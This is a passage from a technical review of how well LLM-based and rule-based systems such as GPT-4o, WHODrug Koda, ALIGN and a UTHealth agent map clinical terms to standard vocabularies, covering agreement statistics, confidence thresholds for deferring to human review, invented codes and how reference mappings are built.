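Here Pₒ is the observed agreement, and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater assigned labels at random but kept their own overall proportion of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

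A 2025 study, *Improving VSAC to OMOP Mapping Using LLM Assisted Curation* (Barrett, Liu and colleagues), shows how far the two measures can differ. Value sets are lists of codes that define a group such as "diabetes" or "beta blockers" for quality measures and other tools. The team translated six of them into OMOP concepts and asked GPT-4o to check the resulting 283 mappings. For each one, the model judged whether the target was equivalent to the source code, broader, narrower or unrelated, and whether the mapping was relevant to the value set's purpose. Four informaticists independently answered the same questions, and their majority vote became the reference.

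The results on relevance were:

| | GPT-4o: relevant | GPT-4o: unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts: relevant** | 277 | 2 |
| **Experts: unrelated** | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4o and the experts agreed on 279 of the 283 mappings, so Pₒ = 279/283 = 0.9859, or 98.6%. Both called 279 mappings relevant and four unrelated, which gives the chance agreement:

Pₑ = (279/283)² + (4/283)² = 0.9721

κ = (0.9859 − 0.9721) / (1 − 0.9721) ≈ 0.49

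So an agreement of almost 99% is only about halfway from chance to perfect agreement. This is because the experts found four mappings that did not belong, and GPT-4o identified only two of them (bottom row of the table).

A program that called every mapping relevant would also have agreed with the experts on 279 of the 283, the same 98.6% agreement as GPT-4o. It would have had a kappa of 0 and caught no errors. Similarly, a reviewer who approves everything an agent proposes will agree with the reference 98.6% of the time if the agent is right that often, and will contribute nothing. Review is meant to find the few wrong mappings, but finding them barely changes percent agreement.

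GPT-4o matched the experts slightly less often on the other question, how each target related to its source code. They agreed on 96.5% of the mappings, yet kappa was 0.92. In the Swedish trial, two coders rated how well each SNOMED CT concept fitted its category. They agreed on 89% of the ratings, but kappa was only 0.49. Both coders had rated more than 85% of the pairs "completely concordant", so much of their agreement could have come from chance.

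Kappa is also unreliable here because, with so few unrelated mappings, one answer can change it a great deal. If GPT-4o had caught three of the four instead of two, kappa would have risen from 0.49 to 0.66. A standard 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 7% to 93%, so Barrett and colleagues' test can't establish whether GPT-4o is good at finding irrelevant mappings. If the model had found 50 of 100 known errors, the interval would narrow to roughly 40% to 60%. Teams that want to measure review should test it on enough wrong mappings and report how many the reviewer caught.

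Kappa also adds little when experts choose concepts from scratch. Two people who pick from 100,000 concepts will almost never agree by chance, so Pₑ is close to zero and kappa is nearly the same as percent agreement. Kappa is most useful when reviewers choose between a few labels, such as "approve" and "reject".

### Consensus panels

Experts who disagree can settle on an answer together. Two rheumatologists did this in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding* (Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues, 2025), which used diagnoses from 100 outpatient letters written between 2013 and 2017 at a hospital in Salford, England. They first coded the same 291 lines of text independently in SNOMED CT. Their codes were identical on 73% of the lines that could be compared. They agreed on 82% of the lines that needed only one code, but on just 8% of those that needed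 several.

A panel of four clinicians then discussed 130 of the lines, and an outside physician decided any dispute. The discussion caught mistakes, such as one rheumatologist's coding of "Mild colitis" as "Disorder of colon", which the panel rejected as too broad. IMO's Concept Tagger, a commercial coding program in the same test, had correctly chosen "Colitis". Scoring the program against that rheumatologist alone would have counted its correct answer as an error.

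But the panel included the two original coders, and its members could see the codes both had chosen. This probably made the reference more like the coders' own answers, which matched it 78% of the time on average, compared with 62% for the program's. The panel also dropped 27 lines that did not contain a diagnosis or were too vague to code, such as "Allergy". Real records contain many such lines, and an agent has to handle them.

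Consensus can also make a reference look more certain than it is. In *Visibility of Community Nursing Within an Administrative Health Classification System*, a 2019 study, two coders mapped 187 nursing concepts. They agreed on 47% at first and on 100% after rounds of discussion. The final figure shows only that these two coders reached agreement, and another pair might have agreed on different mappings.

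Keeping each expert's first answer alongside the agreed one would help, because early disagreement is a sign that a term is hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which studied text labelling rather than term mapping, found that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models disagreed with each other. If the same holds for mappings, an agent's mismatch with the reference is less serious on a contested term than on one everyone finds easy. Scoring can't reflect that difference if the reference contains only the final answers.

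### Several accepted answers

A reference can instead list more than one right answer. OHDSI does this for Ariadne, its experimental system for building vocabularies, which used OpenAI's o3 to select concepts. According to OHDSI's *Evaluation of the exact matching pipeline*, a source term in the reference may have a second, "equally valid" mapping. Each mapping is labeled exact or broad, and only exact ones count as correct. One published run scored 88%, and OHDSI (2026) reported 94% for Ariadne on conditions in a set of slides.

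Accepting several answers for a term is fairer to a mapper who makes a defensible choice other than the reference's preferred one. It also allows for the vocabulary sometimes having two reasonable places for the same idea. However, nobody can list every defensible answer, so some good mappings will still count as wrong. Longer lists also make the test easier, which makes scores from different references hard to compare.

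Even with a second answer available, someone has to decide which mappings count as exact, and those decisions can look arbitrary. In OHDSI's published run, the system mapped "Other forms of acute ischemic heart disease" to "Acute ischemic heart disease", which the scorer marked correct. It also mapped "Other forms of angina pectoris" to "Angina pectoris". The scorer marked this wrong even though it is the concept in the reference, presumably because the reference lists that mapping as broad. For a disorder of the tendon attachments in the leg, the two accepted answers are the same concept, listed once as an exact match and once as a broad one.

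Accepting several answers is also riskier in a working database than in a test, because patients with the same disease can end up under different concepts, as with the lung cancer records coded C34.1 and C34.10. In a pooled study, using the same concept throughout can matter more than which concept the team chooses, which is a good argument for written rules. Before a contest between human and AI mappers in April 2026, OHDSI's organisers published the assumptions that mappings should follow, as aostropolets explains in *MindMeetsMachines Vocabulary Edition @OHDSI EU Symposium*.

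### Credit for closeness

A scorer can also give partial credit to a concept that lies near the reference in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. Del-Pinto and colleagues counted the parent-child steps between two concepts. "Shoulder tendinitis", for example, is two steps below "Disorder of tendon of shoulder region". When a line had several codes, they matched each code with the nearest one in the other set and averaged the distances. If one coder chose "Shoulder tendinitis", the other chose "Disorder of tendon of shoulder region", and both gave the same code for a broken collarbone, the distances were 2 and 0 and the average was 1.

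A computer can apply this method to thousands of mappings without a panel, and the method distinguishes small errors from large ones. Del-Pinto and colleagues tested it against the panel's ratings of "good", "acceptable" and "not acceptable", and concluded that distance was a good proxy for quality. Most of the support for that conclusion comes from easy cases, since 86% of the answers rated "good" were exact matches. Distance was a much weaker guide among the imperfect answers. Almost a third of the "acceptable" ones were more than three steps from the reference, while 60% of the "not acceptable" ones were within three. For example, "Disorder of colon" was only one step from the right answer for "Mild colitis".

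Steps in the hierarchy don't all represent the same difference in meaning. Type 1 and type 2 diabetes are two steps apart, through their shared parent "Diabetes mellitus", the same distance as between shoulder tendinitis and a general disorder of the shoulder's tendons. Substituting type 2 for type 1 would ruin a study of type 1 diabetes, but swapping the two shoulder terms would matter in few studies.

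Del-Pinto and colleagues acknowledge that their panel's ratings are similarly limited because the panel had no particular use in mind. A team working on a specific study can give its experts the study's definition along with each term and ask whether the proposed concept would put the patient in the right group. Experts may agree on this even when they disagree about the best code.

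## Deciding which mappings people review: the WHODrug Koda drug coder

One person working at the pace of the experts in the Jackalope Plus comparison would take about 95 to 215 hours to map 10,000 drug names. Few teams can spend that long on every batch of data, so most need a rule for deciding which mappings a person reviews.

WHODrug Koda codes a drug automatically only when its certainty is high, and leaves the rest to people. It comes from the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden, which maintains the WHODrug dictionary and VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reports of suspected side effects. Koda combines machine learning with hand-written rules and predates the current generation of language models.

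### How Koda chooses a drug

Koda takes the drug name as the reporter wrote it, and can also take the route (how the patient took the drug), the indication (what it was for) and the country. It then selects one record in WHODrug, offers a list of possible records, or leaves the entry uncoded.

The extra fields help because manufacturers reuse names. Astafen is the allergy drug ketotifen in Turkey and paracetamol in South Korea, so the country shows which one the patient took. In Sweden, Losec tablets contain omeprazole magnesium and Losec injections contain omeprazole sodium, so Koda needs the route. Acton used to be a brand of the hormone corticotropin and is now a brand of paracetamol. Koda has no date field, so the route or indication may be the only clue to which Acton was meant.

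UMC trained Koda's machine-learning component on millions of drug entries from VigiBase, annotated by expert coders, and retrains it for every new version of WHODrug. When the extra fields don't determine which drug to select, Koda can apply coding rules. For example, the brand Doxycyclin AL contains different salts of doxycycline depending on the form, and if Koda can't determine which one applies, it selects plain doxycycline. It codes "Magnesium" as the substance magnesium, even though a product with other ingredients is also called Magnesium. These rules are sensible, but they mean a "high certainty" result doesn't always identify the product the patient took.

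UMC tested the value of the extra fields by hiding them. The team took 2,500 distinct entries with ambiguous names and all the fields filled in. Koda coded 2,124 of them at high certainty. When the team hid the country, Koda downgraded 129 of these to suggestions and changed none of the other answers. When the team hid the route and indication instead, Koda downgraded only nine but switched to a different record for another 105, still at high certainty. The new record had the same active substance in 86 of those cases, usually in a less specific form, and a different active substance in the other 19.

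These 19 cases are under 1% of the 2,124, but they show a weakness of any rule based on certainty. Koda gave two different answers for the same drug, depending on whether someone had filled in two optional fields, and the threshold would have accepted both. Missing fields are common. Only about half of the entries in UMC's main evaluation had an informative route, and slightly fewer had an informative indication.

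### The 2022 evaluation

UMC published that evaluation in 2022. It ran the March 2021 release of Koda on 4.8 million drug entries from side-effect reports that VigiBase had received in 2020. Koda coded 89% of the entries at high certainty, made suggestions for 6% and left 5% uncoded.

For comparison, UMC ran a program that accepted a name only if it matched a dictionary entry exactly, ignoring capitalisation. It coded 61%, so the gain of 28 percentage points is over a very simple method. Many organisations keep lists of synonyms from their past coding decisions, and such a list would probably have narrowed the gap.

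Koda's high-certainty answers agreed with the existing VigiBase coding 97% of the time. UMC had produced that coding with a separate automated process that matched text and applied a synonym list, and experts had coded the harder cases by hand. The existing coding has errors of its own, so the 97% measures only agreement with it.

To find out whether Koda or the reference was right when they differed, five drug-coding experts, split into two independent teams, examined 600 entries: 200 where Koda's high-certainty answer differed from the reference, 200 where its suggestions did not include the reference answer, and 200 that it had left uncoded. The teams agreed well, with kappas of 0.81 to 0.89.

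Both teams found Koda's answer at least as good as the reference in over 90% of the high-certainty disagreements and about half of the suggestions. For the uncoded entries, they judged more than 80% of the reference codes either wrong or in need of manual review. Koda's deferral rule therefore mostly worked as it should, leaving entries uncoded when the available information did not support a confident answer.

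These results probably overstate Koda's accuracy somewhat. The experts saw only the four fields that Koda uses, whereas a coder normally has the whole report, so some reference codes that looked wrong may have been right given information elsewhere in the report. The experts also did not review entries where Koda and the reference agreed, and both could be wrong on some of those.

The 89% also depends on which entries UMC included. The team left out entries with two or more non-Latin characters, which Koda can't process, and drugs that had no WHODrug code in VigiBase because their information was invalid or still waiting for a coder. Together these made up 22% of the 6.2 million drugs in the original reports. If Koda could have coded none of them, its automation rate over all the drugs would have been about 69%.

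In an earlier independent test at the drug company Novo Nordisk, on clinical trial medication data, Koda coded 79% of the drugs at high certainty, and 96% of those codes matched the company's own. The automation rate was lower than UMC's figure, and the accuracy was almost the same. Both sets of figures are for old releases, so Koda's current performance may be different.

### Automation rate and accuracy

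The automation rate is the share of source terms that a system maps with no individual human review. Accuracy among accepted items is the share of those automatic mappings that are correct. Loosening the acceptance threshold usually raises the automation rate but lowers accuracy, because the system accepts more doubtful mappings.

For 10,000 entries like those in UMC's evaluation, and taking the reference as correct, the two methods would give roughly these results:

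| | Exact text matching | Koda |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted automatically | 6,100 | 8,900 |
| Wrong among the accepted | 60 | 267 |
| Sent to people | 3,900 | 1,100 |

Compared with exact matching, Koda leaves people 2,800 fewer entries to handle but makes about 207 more errors. Its error rate on the 2,800 entries is around 7%, compared with 1% for exact matching. The 7% is approximate because the published percentages are rounded, and the 1% understates exact matching's errors because UMC's reference coding also starts with text matching. Even so, Koda's 97% average combines easy names with harder ones, on which it makes far more errors.

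If the experts' verdicts on the sample hold for all 267, the reference was clearly better in fewer than 27 cases. But a team would be unwise to assume the same about its own data, particularly if its coding rules differ. UMC tested Koda with settings that partly reflected its own conventions and notes that other settings might have done worse.

The final accuracy also depends on the reviewers:

Final accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × r

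Here, a is the automation rate, p is the accuracy among accepted entries and r is the reviewers' accuracy on the entries they receive. With Koda's figures and perfect reviewers, overall accuracy is 0.89 × 0.97 + 0.11 × 1 = 97.3%. If the reviewers get only 90% of their entries right, it falls to 96.2%. Better review of the 1,100 deferred entries can't remove any of the 267 errors, because those are among the accepted entries, which nobody reviews.

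About 600 of the 1,100 deferred entries would come with suggestions, usually just one. In UMC's data, the suggestions included the reference answer 76% of the time. At that rate, 144 of the 600 entries would lack it. The experts preferred the reference in a little under half of such cases, so a reviewer who always accepted a suggestion would make about 65 avoidable mistakes.

*Semi-automatic translation of medicine usage data (in Dutch, free-text)* (2023) describes SORTA, a program that coded drug names from COVID-19 questionnaires in a Dutch project. With a confidence threshold of 100%, it coded 27% to 61% of the cases automatically. Lowering the threshold to 83% raised the range to 34% to 69%, only seven or eight more cases in a hundred. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the extra matches are wrong. Earlier studies in the same programme had coded every drug by hand, partly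 because the researchers did not want to accept even a small percentage of errors from software they couldn't inspect.

Some trials still have people code every entry. In *Optimising medication data collection in a large-scale clinical trial* (2019), a neural network offered 20 ranked codes for each free-text drug entry, but two coders independently chose the code and a third settled any disagreement. The network reduced searching but assigned no codes automatically. This takes far more labour than Koda's approach, but it gives two people a chance to notice a mistake in each entry.

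### Checking a sample of the accepted mappings

A team that accepts 8,900 mappings automatically can still check some of them. Suppose an expert examines 300, drawn at random, and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of a clean sample would be:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This equals 5% when p is 0.99%. The team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a shortcut, the upper limit after a sample with no errors is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

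A limit of 1% still allows for up to 89 wrong mappings among the 8,900. Lowering it to 0.1% in a large dataset would require people to check about 3,000 items without finding an error, which is a lot of work when the threshold was supposed to reduce their reviewing.

A sample is more useful for detecting a high error rate than for measuring it precisely. If 3% of the accepted mappings were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain nine errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 9,000. But if the expert found nine errors, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.4% to 5.6%, or roughly 120 to 500 errors in the full set.

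The sample has to come from the accepted mappings, because the errors people find among the deferred ones can't be used to estimate how many got past the threshold. A team can also sample more heavily from the harder cases. In the example above, 150 entries from the group that exact matching could not code would contain about 11 errors, while 150 from all the accepted entries would contain four or five. The team should report the two groups separately, since pooling them would overstate the overall error rate. Either kind of sample could easily miss a rare error that matters to a particular study, so the team should also check every drug and event the study depends on.

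### Koda in current software

Some companies that build Koda into their products don't treat its high-certainty answers as final. Veeva, which sells software for processing side-effect reports, added automatic WHODrug coding with Koda in its 26R1 release. The feature returns only high-confidence matches, but Veeva tells users they are "suggestions only and must be reviewed". If users follow this instruction, the automation rate is zero, and Koda's 89% is the share of entries that arrive with a prefilled answer.

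The instruction is a reasonable precaution, but the review may not be very effective. At 97% accuracy, a reviewer will see about 32 right answers for every wrong one, which favors automation bias. The software may also make approval very easy. Viedoc's *Auto coding with WHODrug Koda*, a demonstration of its trial software, shows coders accepting a suggested drug name and code with one click instead of searching for them. Viedoc does at least mark suggestions with a lowercase "a" and applied codes with a capital "A", so a later reader can tell the code began as a suggestion.

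Reviewers also need to know how Veeva's software chooses between several WHODrug records that fit a product. It selects one with no specified manufacturer or, failing that, the one with the lowest product identifier. This gives consistent results, but a low identifier is not evidence that the patient took that product.

In its 26R2 release, Veeva also uses Koda to fill in missing product identifiers for a company's own drugs. This happens in the background when someone creates or updates a product's registration on a case, so a wrong identifier is probably easier to miss than a wrong suggestion shown on screen.

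### ALIGN: a language model that defers

ALIGN applies a similar rule to a language model. In *Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN*, Seedat, Tozzi and colleagues (2024) tested it on records from 22 trials in rheumatoid arthritis and lupus. The system assigned MedDRA codes to medical-history terms and ATC codes to medications. ATC codes group drugs by the organ they act on and then, at finer levels, by their medical and chemical properties.

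Choosing an ATC code often requires more than the drug's name. Acetylcysteine has three ATC codes, one as a cough remedy, one for the eyes and one as an antidote, so the right code depends on the route, dose or use.

ALIGN works in three stages:

1. It collects candidate codes. One search compares meanings through embeddings, another compares keywords, and a language model proposes further codes after listing synonyms and background information.
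2. It looks up the official description of each candidate and asks a separate language model whether the source term is consistent with it. Candidates that fail this check are dropped.
3. It presents the remaining candidates to the model as a multiple-choice question with a "None of the above" option, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each choice.

From these probabilities ALIGN calculates the entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its bets:

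H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of option i. If the model gives one option 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. If it gives the four options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the entropy is 1.28. A team sets an entropy limit and sends every term that exceeds it to a person.

Entropy measures the model's uncertainty only among the options on the list. If the earlier stages failed to find the right code, or dropped it, the model may choose a wrong one with high confidence. The "None of the above" option is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the model selects it when the right code is missing. Confidence rules have missed errors in practice, including with a classifier for ICD-10-CM and SNOMED CT discussed later.

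With GPT-4o-mini, ALIGN chose the right ATC code at the fourth level, the finest level tested, for 72% of the medications in the arthritis trials and 73% in the lupus trials. It was much more accurate on the common medications that made up 80% of the records (89% and 86%) than on the uncommon ones (70% and 73%). GPT-4o raised overall accuracy to 78% and 81%, but cost about two cents per code instead of less than a tenth of a cent. Newer models would probably score higher.

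The medical-history results look better, and ALIGN with GPT-4o-mini got 87% and 90% right at the most specific MedDRA level tested. But these results are weak evidence of how well ALIGN would code a doctor's own wording, because the team gave it MedDRA's preferred terms and asked for the groups above them, which MedDRA already links to those terms. A simpler method that retrieved candidates and had the model choose among them did about as well.

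When ALIGN sent the most uncertain 30% of medications to people, the final ATC accuracy rose by about 17 percentage points, to around 90%. Sending a random 30% would have given only about 81%, so the entropy score picked out many of the errors.

However, no one reviewed the deferred terms. Seedat and colleagues assumed that people would map every one correctly. On that assumption, out of every 100 terms, people map 30 correctly and ALIGN maps 60 of the other 70 correctly. The headline accuracy of 90% therefore overstates the accuracy of the mappings that nobody checks, which is about 86%. For 10,000 medications, people would handle 3,000, and about 1,000 of the 7,000 accepted mappings would be wrong.

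The assumption that reviewers make no mistakes is also optimistic. The team found the hormone pill Anovlar under three different ATC codes within one study, for the same route of administration. If reviewers got 80% of the deferred terms right, the final accuracy would fall from 90% to about 84%. They would also have to search the vocabulary themselves, because ALIGN's list often lacks the right code. With GPT-4o-mini, the codes that ALIGN kept included the right one for only 79% of the arthritis medications and 78% of the lupus ones, and the missing codes are probably concentrated among the hard cases that ALIGN would defer.

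### Kineret: specialists for the remaining 15%

Kineret, the Israeli hospital programme, divided the work similarly on real data. The model mapped 85% of the 64,000 source terms, leaving about 9,600 for specialists. If one in ten of the model's mappings was wrong, roughly the worst case that the reported accuracy allows, about 5,400 terms would be mapped incorrectly. Rappoport and colleagues report that each specialist worked independently, so nobody else checked the specialists' mappings for mistakes.

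Most of the terms that were hardest for the model to map were drugs. Many had Israeli brand names that are in no international vocabulary, and the automated method mapped most of these. Pharmacists mapped the ones it could not, using the active ingredients, ATC codes and route. The programme's database holds almost 98 million drug records, but the team reports accuracy only per term, not per record.

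Each of the six hospitals had about 55,000 or 56,000 source codes, and only 13 or 14 of them were left unmapped. The Thai team, whose experts reviewed every term, left 2% unmapped. At that rate, each hospital would have more than 1,000 unmapped codes. The vocabularies and local terms are different, and Kineret may have had easier codes. But the system could also have mapped terms that had no good target, and checking a random sample of the accepted mappings would help show whether it did.

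Kineret periodically reloads its whole database and applies the current mappings to all past records. When someone changes a mapping, the next load applies the change to patients' histories too, whether it is a correction or a new mistake.

### The Korean tool: reusing approved mappings

A tool from Kakao Healthcare, a South Korean company, also reuses mapping decisions across hospitals. Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of SNOMED CT Automated Mapping Tool*, tested it on diagnoses and surgical procedures from four hospital networks. GPT-4o translated Korean terms into English, and an embedding model searched for similar SNOMED CT terms when there was no exact match. The search also covered mappings that experts had already approved for other hospitals. Once a mapping is approved, the tool applies it to every other instance of the same source term in the same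 domain, such as diagnoses or procedures, including instances at other hospitals.

The benefit depended on how similar the hospitals' terms were. Adding other networks' approved mappings raised the accuracy of the tool's first choice for diagnoses from 73% to 97% at Ewha Womans University's hospitals, but only from 69% to 73% at Korea University's. Park and colleagues suggest that the networks with the largest gains had shared record systems, so most of their terms were identical to ones that experts had already mapped.

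Reuse saves work and keeps mappings consistent, but one wrong approval can recur at every hospital that uses the term. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis in neurology and mitral stenosis in cardiology. Both are diagnoses, so the exception for different domains would not stop a neurologist's mapping from being reused for heart patients. Park and colleagues avoid this problem by having people expand abbreviations before mapping begins. Other ambiguous terms and reviewer mistakes could still get through.

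The accuracy figures would not necessarily reveal such an error. Five terminology experts and a physician reviewed the reference mappings internally, and two other physicians then reviewed them externally. If the reviewers had made the same mistake at two hospitals, the tool would have copied it from one to the other and been marked correct. Park and colleagues did not measure how often the experts agreed, so there is no estimate of how many reference mappings were debatable. UMC's coding of VigiBase has the same weakness, because its experts add their decisions to a synonym list that the automated process reuses.

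The tool cut the share of terms that people mapped by hand from 100% to 70%, and the average time per term from 10 minutes to 2.4. The reported reduction of "up to 90%" in manual workload covers only the final processing of each mapping table, which fell from 30 minutes to three, so the overall saving was smaller. By March 2026 the tool had processed 189,455 terms from 12 university hospitals. With so many terms, a team that reuses mappings should check the widely shared ones most carefully, and link every copy to the original approval so that it can withdraw all the copies at once.

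### When there are too many uncertain cases

Even a good threshold can leave people with more cases than they can review. *Validating LLM-Based extraction of clinical events*, a 2026 poster by Martínez-Alcalá, Peñaranda-Navazo and colleagues, gives an extreme example. It describes a search for suicide, suicide attempts and suicidal thoughts in doctors' notes from BIFAP, a Spanish database with more than two billion health records from 30 million patients. The task was to classify passages and then store the events as SNOMED CT concepts, so it is only partly terminology mapping, but the system had the same kind of review threshold.

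The team first used more than 70 text patterns to find notes that might be relevant. A small, fast model then classified them. When its confidence was too low, it passed the case to a larger model, Qwen-2.5 7B, or to a person. In preliminary tests, the system had F1 scores of 0.97 for completed suicide and 0.93 for suicidal thoughts. It escalated only 9% of cases.

Nine percent of two billion is 180 million. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take one person 1.5 million hours, or more than 900 years of full-time work. The actual number needing review may be much smaller, because the poster does not report how many notes passed the first filter. But even if only 1% of the notes passed, reviewing 9% of those would take one person about nine years. Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues call manual review on the full scale "currently unfeasible".

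Terminology mappings are usually more manageable to review than notes about suicide, because one decision can cover every record that contains the same term, while nearly every passage in the notes is different. Kineret's 64,000 mapped terms, for example, are used in a database with more than a billion laboratory results and other measurements. Koda's queue would also shrink if people reviewed each distinct entry once, since the 4.8 million entries in UMC's evaluation contained only about 907,000 different combinations of name, route, indication and country.

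A team with a fixed number of reviewers can estimate its review queue before it chooses a threshold. If it has 10,000 distinct entries and time to review 500, it needs an automation rate of at least 95%, well above the 89% that Koda reached. To close the gap, it can find more reviewers, map fewer terms, or lower the threshold and accept more errors. If it lowers the threshold, it should sample the mappings this adds to the automated set to estimate how many are wrong.

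Martínez-Alcalá and colleagues propose better automatic ways to resolve uncertainty, or more language models to check the doubtful cases. This may be the only practical option for a database as large as BIFAP. But two models can make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on similar data, so people would still need to check a sample of the cases where the models agree.

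## Testing agents against existing mappings: the Texas and Montefiore studies

A hospital that has already mapped its records can test an agent with little extra work by running it on the same terms and comparing its mappings with the existing ones. Agreement alone is a poor measure of accuracy because the existing mappings may be wrong. Teams at UTHealth Houston in Texas and at Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, therefore asked experts to judge both the existing mappings and the new ones.

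### The UTHealth agent

The agent that Ahn and colleagues built at UTHealth in 2025 looks up each term in Athena through the Model Context Protocol. Its prompt forbids the model to make up identifiers and requires it to return the concept's identifier, name, domain, class, vocabulary and validity, a link to the concept's page, and the reasons for the choice. Users can override the default preference for standard concepts, for example to get ICD-9 codes for older data.

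The fixed fields make some mistakes easy to spot, such as a drug concept proposed for a laboratory test. They are less help in judging whether another concept would have been better, because the output gives only one concept, without alternatives or a confidence rating. The tool's current documentation, OHNLP's *OMOP MCP Server*, gives the example of "Temperature Temporal Scanner - RR", which the agent maps to a LOINC concept for body temperature at the temporal artery. The stated reason, that the concept represents temperature measured there, doesn't account for "RR". Those letters might mean "recovery room", and a reviewer would have to find out whether they matter.

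The same documentation describes a version that searches through a service called OMOPHub instead of Athena. The published results are for the Athena version, and a different search service could return different candidates.

### Lookup as a guard against invented codes

Ahn and colleagues ran the agent on 48 drug terms with and without access to Athena to test whether it needed the lookup. They chose drugs because drug names vary less than most medical terms. The agent gave a real identifier with the matching name for all 48 terms with access and for none without it. It averaged 5.5 seconds per term with access and 2.1 seconds without.

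The failures without lookup are good evidence that a model should not supply OMOP identifiers from memory, but much weaker evidence about how well it interprets the terms. The identifiers are arbitrary numbers, such as 4329847 for a heart attack, and a model can identify a drug correctly without having memorised its number.

Newer models have the same weakness. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 give SNOMED CT codes for medical phrases in hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from memory, 11% to 19% of their codes did not exist in the American edition. The share was 19% to 55% when each distinct code was counted once, because many of the invented codes appeared only once or twice. Short blood-test abbreviations caused the most trouble.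 For "MCV", the average volume of a red blood cell, GPT-5.2 sometimes gave a LOINC code instead of a SNOMED CT one. One of these LOINC codes was for the right test, but another was for the maximum dimension of a tumour.

Born and colleagues then had the models choose from five concepts that a search had retrieved. GPT-5.2 invented no codes, and the two Claude models invented one each. But only 16% of GPT-5.2's answers matched the reference, compared with 72% when it found and coded the phrases from memory. The lists of five may often have lacked the right concept. The size of the drop is uncertain because much of the reference came from a competing system sold by Emtelligent, the team's employer. The count of invented codes doesn't depend on the reference, since anyone can check the codes against SNOMED CT.

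The two codes that slipped through show that a model given a list may still choose a code outside it. A program can catch such codes by checking the model's answer afterwards. *Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) describes an ICD-10 coding system that rejects any code missing from the official codebook. This removes every nonexistent code, but a real code for a condition that the patient doesn't have can still get through. The pipeline behind *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), a benchmark for health-record systems, is stricter. It discards every SNOMED CT identifier that its language model proposes and treats the model's ICD codes only as candidates. Of 53,746 diagnosis mentions, 7.3% had a code that the pipeline had flagged as unvalidated and another 5% had no code, so people would still have many mentions to check.

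Ahn and colleagues describe their safeguards as instructions in the prompt, not as a filter of this kind. Even so, all 198 answers the agent gave with lookup, across the team's two tests, were real concepts. When a sample contains no errors, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 3 divided by the sample size, so with lookup the agent probably invents codes for less than about 1.5% of similar terms.

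The June 2026 slides in OHDSI's *Generative AI and Foundational Models Workgroup* (2026) list hallucination as a challenge but largely play it down, on the grounds that models just need good grounding, meaning reliable information to work from. This seems right for invented codes. Once an agent searches properly, checking that codes are correctly formatted and exist adds little. When Wu and colleagues removed this check from LabBridge, the laboratory agent, its accuracy fell by only one to three percentage points. Most of the remaining errors were real codes with the wrong meaning.

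### The 150 terms that experts had already mapped

The second UTHealth test measured errors of meaning. It used the 150 terms from the hospital's working database, which covered measurements, procedures and medications. For each term, one of the two evaluators scored the existing expert mapping and the agent's mapping as 0 (completely wrong), 1 (usable) or 2 (optimal). The agent gave a real concept for all 150 terms, and the experts had done so for 142. The scores for those 142 were:

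| Score | Agent | Existing expert mappings |
|---|---|---|
| 2, optimal | 99 (69.7%) | 91 (64.1%) |
| 1, usable | 31 (21.8%) | 16 (11.3%) |
| 0, completely wrong | 12 (8.5%) | 35 (24.6%) |
| Mean score | 1.61 | 1.39 |

The difference in scores was statistically significant (p = 0.0073). Most of it came from the agent having 23 fewer completely wrong mappings, while the agent had only eight more optimal ones. The agent also had almost twice as many mappings that were merely usable, and some of those could be a problem for a study that depends on the missing detail.

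The agent's 12 completely wrong answers were all real codes. Lookup had ensured only that the codes were structurally valid, so a database query would have passed all 12. If the same rate held for 10,000 terms, about 850 mappings would be completely wrong, and only someone who compared them with the source terms could find them. The 95% confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 5% to 14%, because the sample size was only 142.

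The agent also mapped the other eight terms, for which the experts had found no concept. Ahn and colleagues count this as a further success, but they count any real identifier as a success, whether or not it fits the term. The experts may have left some of these terms unmapped because the vocabulary had no good match, in which case the agent should have done the same. The team compared relevance scores only for the 142 terms that both the experts and the agent had mapped, which excludes these eight. If all eight mappings were completely wrong, the agent's rate of completely wrong mappings would rise from 8.5% to 13.3%.

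A mapping agent needs an option to return no match. In OHDSI's Ariadne, a search returns 25 candidates by default, and the model can indicate that none is an exact match.

### How far to trust the UTHealth scores

Only one of the two evaluators scored each term, so the study can't show how often they would have agreed. This matters because experts frequently disagree about mappings. It affects the error rates more than the comparison between the agent and the experts, because the same person scored both mappings for a term and a strict evaluator would have marked down both.

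The lack of reported blinding is a bigger concern because the evaluators were apparently co-authors. The paper credits three of its authors with the "independent evaluation". An evaluator who wanted the agent to do well and knew which answers it had given could have favoured it unintentionally. However, one scoring rule favoured the experts. When they had mapped a term to several concepts, only the highest-scoring one counted, while the agent had a single attempt.

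Bias could have widened the gap between 12 completely wrong mappings and 35, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it. The test also did not compare the agent with experts working under the same conditions. The original mappers may have used an older vocabulary, had less time, or known something about the data that the evaluators did not. The system could run on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, but the team reports one set of results without separating the two models.

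The safest conclusion is that if a quarter, or even an eighth, of a random sample of the hospital's working mappings were completely wrong, running an agent over old mappings to find suspicious ones would be worthwhile at 6.2 seconds per term. With that many errors, a team also can't measure an agent's accuracy just by counting how often it reproduces the old mappings.

### The Montefiore pipeline

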